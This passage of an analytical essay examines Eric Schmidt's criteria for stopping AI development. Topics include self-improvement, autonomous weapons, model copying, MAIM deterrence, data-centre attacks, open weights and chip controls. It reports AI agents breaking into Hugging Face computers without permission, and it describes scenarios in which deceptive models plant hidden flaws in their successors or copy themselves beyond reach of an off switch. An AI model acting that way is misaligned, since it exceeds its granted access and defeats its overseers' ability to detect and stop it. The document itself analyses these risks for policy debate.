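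This was probably the closest any company had come to announcing that it had reached one of Schmidt's criteria, and Anthropic did not unplug anything. Schmidt's wording did not require it to, since he would act only on self-improvement "which you can't control". But this condition makes the rule hard to use. When progress doubles in speed, there is no obvious moment to stop, and if developers wait for proof that they have lost control, they may no longer be able to act. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a similar warning that September from several of the field's pioneers.

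Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the threshold. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the estimate properly.

Bengio also warns that if deceptive agents help design the next generation of models, they might plant hidden flaws that people do not understand. An off switch would not help if nobody knew it was needed. He wants only trustworthy systems without goals to do this work.

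Schmidt has been more cautious about timing than many of his friends. At Harvard in December 2025, according to The Sociable, he said people in San Francisco expected recursive self-improvement in two years, and added, "I double that to four years." METR's estimate is compatible with his, since he meant AI that learns on its own, but it does show that the change can start well before AI stops needing human help.

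### Weapons and escape

On weapons, Schmidt cited an existing rule, the US military's Directive 3000.09. He said it is "generally known" as "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control", and that it is a line the country cannot cross. The directive uses neither phrase. The version in force when he spoke, which the Pentagon issued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

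That standard is looser than "human in the loop," which usually means that a person approves each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons under certain conditions, and most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon, and leave the choice of individual targets to the machine.

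The directive answers some questions that Schmidt's other criteria leave open. It names the officials who decide, and requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits of time and place to end the engagement or ask an operator for instructions. But it is Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change, and it binds no other country. It also covers access that people grant on purpose, whereas the Hugging Face agents got into computers that nobody had given them permission to use. A rule about buying weapons would not stop an agent from doing the same to a military network.

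A delay would matter most for Schmidt's last criterion, unauthorised copying. Developers can look for it by monitoring what leaves their computers, and a leading model's files are large enough to give them some chance of noticing. While an agent runs on its developer's machines, the developer can turn it off, even if it has broken into someone else's. Once a working copy runs elsewhere, turning off the original doesn't stop the copy. An off switch is therefore a poor remedy for copying, which developers have to prevent in the first place.

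### Whether stopping works

When Schmidt claimed in April 2025 that stopping fails in a competitive market, recent history supported him. Bengio himself said of the 2023 letter that "nobody paused". In 2026, however, two of the leading companies paused.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI noticed a problem, stopped the work and restarted it with tighter limits, much as Schmidt had proposed. However, the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and the Hugging Face case suggests that noticing a problem can take much longer.

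Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced a different kind of delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

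A company can stop despite competition, but stopping alone may buy almost no time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) modelled the six-week training delay. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

That estimate favours Schmidt, though it comes from a model of the future and measures only one benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security flaw, the delay could be worthwhile even if it does not postpone dangerous capabilities. Short pauses by single companies are also weak evidence of what a joint pause would do. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their successors. Such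 a slowdown would address Schmidt's objection because no participant would lose ground to another. But rivals would have to agree to it and check on each other, and Schmidt's account of the race with China gives reasons to doubt that they would.

### Proving that someone is human

Sidhu also asked whether policing AI might produce "the ultimate surveillance state". Schmidt said he was "very, very committed to individual freedom", but that misinformation had made proof of identity necessary. He said the proof could show that a user is human without revealing anything else. Sidhu suggested zero-knowledge proofs, and Schmidt agreed that they were the most obvious method.

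A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In a simple version, a person's phone holds a secret number x and publishes y = gˣ, where g is a publicly known number. The arithmetic wraps round at a huge fixed value, like hours on a clock, which makes it practically impossible to work back from y to x. To prove that it holds x, the phone picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ to a website. The website replies with a random number c, and the phone answers with s = r + cx. The website then checks that gˢ = t × yᶜ. The answer reveals nothing about x because the random r disguises it, but a phone without x would almost certainly fail the check.

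Before a phone can prove that its owner is human, an issuer such as a government office has to check the person and add y to a list of verified people. The phone can then use a more elaborate proof to show that it holds the secret behind some entry on the list, without showing which one. It can also combine its secret with a website's name to produce a code that is always the same on that site and different on every other. The site can then refuse a second account from the same person, but two sites cannot use the codes to link that person's accounts.

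The mathematics protects the user from the website, but everyone still has to trust the issuer, which could refuse people or register fake ones. A verified person could also sell the secret or give it to an AI agent. Sidhu also asked about stopping people from misusing AI models, which proof of humanity doesn't address. Schmidt's answer for agents was that "we want to be able to watch". The records of what an agent does for someone may include private messages, medical questions and business plans, and a proof that the user is human doesn't hide them from whoever is watching.

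## Competition with China, sabotage and open models

To explain why competition with China worried him, Schmidt described a hypothetical race to superintelligence in which Sidhu is the good guy, he is the bad guy, and Sidhu is six months ahead. Sidhu's company has 1,000 programmers and is building a million artificial ones, which need only electricity and never quit. Schmidt concludes that he can never catch up and that Sidhu will soon have the means to destroy him. He tries to steal Sidhu's code, plant spies on the staff and corrupt the model to get a day ahead. When this fails, his next choice is to bomb the data centre.

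Schmidt also recalled Kissinger's view that war with China would most likely begin by accident, and compared it to the small event in 1914 that grew into a world war over one summer. In Schmidt's own scenario, however, the attacker makes a reasoned decision to bomb, and would do so even if he had misjudged how close his rival was.

### Why six months might matter

The scenario depends on the premise that "it is the slope of your improvement that determines everything" (Coconote's transcript). Schmidt attributed this to network effects. That term usually means that a product becomes more useful as more people use it, but his example describes AI that speeds up work on the next AI.

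Suppose a single number could measure an AI system's ability. Two rivals both start at 1, but the follower starts six months after the leader. In the steady case, ability doubles every six months. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first four take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. The follower's numbers are the same in both cases, because it is still in its first doubling.

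| Months since the leader started | Leader, steady | Leader, accelerating | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 11.25 | 3.7 | 16 | 1.8 |

In the steady case the leader is always twice as able as the follower. In the accelerating case, after 11.25 months the leader has doubled its ability four times and the follower has not doubled once, so the leader is almost nine times as able. Yet the follower is still only six months behind, and would reach 16 times the starting ability in month 17.25. "I will not be able to catch you" is therefore true only if the leader uses those six months to shut out its rival, or if it keeps accelerating. It cannot accelerate for long, because the doubling times add up to 12 months and ability would become infinite at the end of the first year. Shortages of chips or electricity, or the time experiments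 take, would stop the acceleration at some point, and the size of the gap depends on when that happens.

The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic could be the first step of an acceleration or a one-time gain, and what is known so far could fit either.

Estimates of China's lag are hard to interpret too. In May 2026 Schmidt said the latest analysis put it at under six months, which he compared to nanoseconds, and that a year earlier he had thought it was one to two years. He made the remarks at his organisation's exhibition in Washington, according to *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If both countries were on the same curve, the lag would stay constant, so a shrinking lag would mean China was moving faster or learning from the leader. But the change may have been mostly in Schmidt's own estimate. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably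 won't work* already put China about six months behind in 2025. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the same figure in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Schmidt's scenario also has a six-month lag.

A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If the whole industry's pace doubled, it would make as much progress in six months as it previously made in a year.

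Schmidt also assumed that both sides were on the same path. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) disputes this, arguing that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories has less reason to bomb a laboratory ahead in the race to superintelligence, unless it believes the laboratory is about to make the government's weapons useless.

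### From danger to deterrence

Schmidt told the TED audience that "the foreign policy people have not thought about this". He had proposed a way to deal with it the month before, in a paper written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any major power would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

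The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would survive long enough to retaliate. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state would attack before its rival had won. It would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a model during training, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance which projects would provoke which response, to build data centres far from cities, and to agree on inspections.

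They deny that they are advocating attacks. They argue that rivals will be tempted to sabotage a bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone writes about it, so states should make the threat predictable enough that nobody has to carry it out. In the talk, Schmidt described the temptation as a path to catastrophe but did not mention this proposed remedy.

### Whether the threat would work

On the day Schmidt spoke, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published one of the earliest detailed critiques of the proposal. *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares it with the usual conditions for deterrence. Each side has to know which action will bring a response, the other side has to be able to detect that action, and the threatened response has to be believable and severe enough to outweigh the gain.

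Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. MIRI objects that this is too late, since the last steps to superintelligence might follow too quickly for anyone to respond. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that in most projections the last stage takes months or years. They added that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because a power grid failure is obvious, whereas AI takes over laboratory research gradually.

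Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a rival's progress in AI is hard to detect. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Arnold worries that a country might be attacked for stockpiling chips meant for a national cloud service, or might make a breakthrough that nobody abroad notices until too late. Knowing this, each side has a reason to strike first. MIRI adds that the proposal is partly circular, since states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to make the threat.

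Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect spying to provide enough information at first, and chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections to improve on it later. Their first point is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but a weaker defence of MAIM itself, because a threat that depends on bad information is unreliable wherever that information comes from.

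MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers monitor training closely and can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, questioned whether the threat would change anyone's mind. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage.

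Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps going. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if sabotage threatens only the riskiest methods, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. They also think that few governments would persist against a determined response. Apart from that last prediction, these claims are about slowing a race, a more modest aim than deterring one.

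The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney, who also question whether superintelligence would bring world domination, note that the victim could make threats of its own. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer living with American dominance to risking nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that vague warnings deter. But the threat also shows how the United States might deter an attack on its data centres, in which case MAIM would not restrain the United States. They answer that small first steps give both sides time to back down, and that governments will come to see sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. Neither has happened yet, and the second would require governments to treat a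 large training run as an act of war.

Deterrence by sabotage needs AI projects to stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could take as an escalation. Some critics propose the opposite. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for making the AI industry more resilient, so that fear of another country reaching AGI first is less likely to cause a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. MIRI would keep the threat of sabotage but move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which are easier to see. That would mean giving up, or at least delaying, some of the benefits of advanced AI.

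### Data centres in the Iran war

Iran attacked American-owned data centres less than a year after the talk. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that Iranian drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and that another strike damaged its infrastructure in Bahrain. In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. The sites were still offline that month, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

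Iran has said that at least one attack was deliberate. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced in July that they had targeted what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. The announcement is stronger evidence of what Iran intended than of how much damage the attack did.

The strikes make Schmidt's scenario easier to believe in one respect, because Iran attacked commercial data centres and its drones caused damage that Amazon had not repaired six months later. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, against cloud-computing sites in neighbouring countries, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If China bombed a laboratory's data centre in Texas, it would be starting a war with a nuclear power.

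The aftermath also partly supports MIRI's view that attacks mostly cause delay. Most of Amazon's customers had moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent. A company training a frontier model would find moving harder, because it needs a very large number of closely connected chips and few other sites could take over.

### Open models

Schmidt said China was likely to lead in open-source AI "unless something changes", while the largest American companies kept their best models closed. He thought this was dangerous because publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities around the world, including any that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sidhu asked how that fitted with Schmidt's earlier advice that America should embrace open-source AI. Schmidt called it a "wicked" problem. He said Google had built much of its technology on open software and scientists depend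 on sharing their work, but no one knows what to do when a dangerous open model reaches "the Osama bin Ladens of the world". He said the industry's consensus was that open models were "not quite at the point of national or global danger".

His forecast about China has held up. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026, and by 3 December it led all open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

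The same model makes his reassurance look dated. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33. Finding and exploiting flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, so a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the missing material, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

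A high score on this test is not evidence of an actual attack, and the test does not measure biological knowledge, which also worries Schmidt. Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, though OpenAI could at least switch them off.

MAIM offers little help with this problem, because a state can threaten a rival's data centre but not thousands of copies of a model on computers around the world. Hendrycks and colleagues address the problem separately, under nonproliferation. They want states to keep the most dangerous models' weights away from terrorists, as states do with materials for weapons. States can do this only before a developer publishes the weights, and Chinese companies and their government decide whether to publish those of Chinese models.

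Open models also complicate the race scenario. Schmidt noted that because DeepSeek had published its methods, American companies "immediately got the benefit" of them. When one country publishes its work, its rival has less reason to steal it and is less likely to fall far behind. But publication also increases the number of other people who can misuse what the two countries build.

### Chips and supply chains

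The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Schmidt said this was the main complaint of the Chinese participants in his unofficial talks. He thought DeepSeek had partly overcome the restrictions with more efficient algorithms. In May 2026 he said that he and others in government had worked very hard on the restrictions. They had seemed to succeed, he said, but were starting to fail because Chinese engineers were building excellent models on weaker hardware such as Huawei's Ascend chips.

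A six-month lag shows that the controls have not secured the lead of several years that would make the race safe for the side in front. It does not prove that they failed, since China might have been level without them. *Superintelligence Strategy* also gives chip controls a different purpose, keeping large amounts of computing power away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and China's progress is little evidence of whether they could do that.

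The United States depends on China too. Schmidt pointed out that American computers need Chinese packaging and other "boring" components, and that the 145 percent tariffs then in force put the supply at risk. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, exploiting such fragile supply chains is one way to disrupt a rival's AI project without attacking anything.

### How Schmidt's view of China changed

At TED2025, Schmidt called the contest between the United States and China "the defining battle". Four months later, in a New York Times essay, he and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI for his office, criticised Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI. They argued that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive, and that America risked falling behind China, which was more interested in using existing AI. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario he described at TED, in which both countries are on the same path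 and the first to arrive wins everything. If he and Xu were right, the more likely danger for America was that other countries would build their economies on Chinese technology.

He has since moved further in that direction. In May 2026 he said he liked having a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open models, because it put the technology largely outside the control of America or anyone else. On 22 October he told a business conference in San Francisco that Chinese models had advantages in cost and speed of deployment, and that most countries would end up using them. He added that the contest was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two countries should talk and cooperate. This account comes from *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a short item in the state-owned China Daily (中国日报), which has an obvious interest in quoting his friendliest remarks.

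Those lines contradict his earlier warning less than they seem to. A race that ended in bombing would be bad for both countries, so even as rivals they share an interest in preventing it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI security at the White House on 24 September, though Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, suggested that Xi might answer any request to slow down by telling the Americans to control their own AI first.
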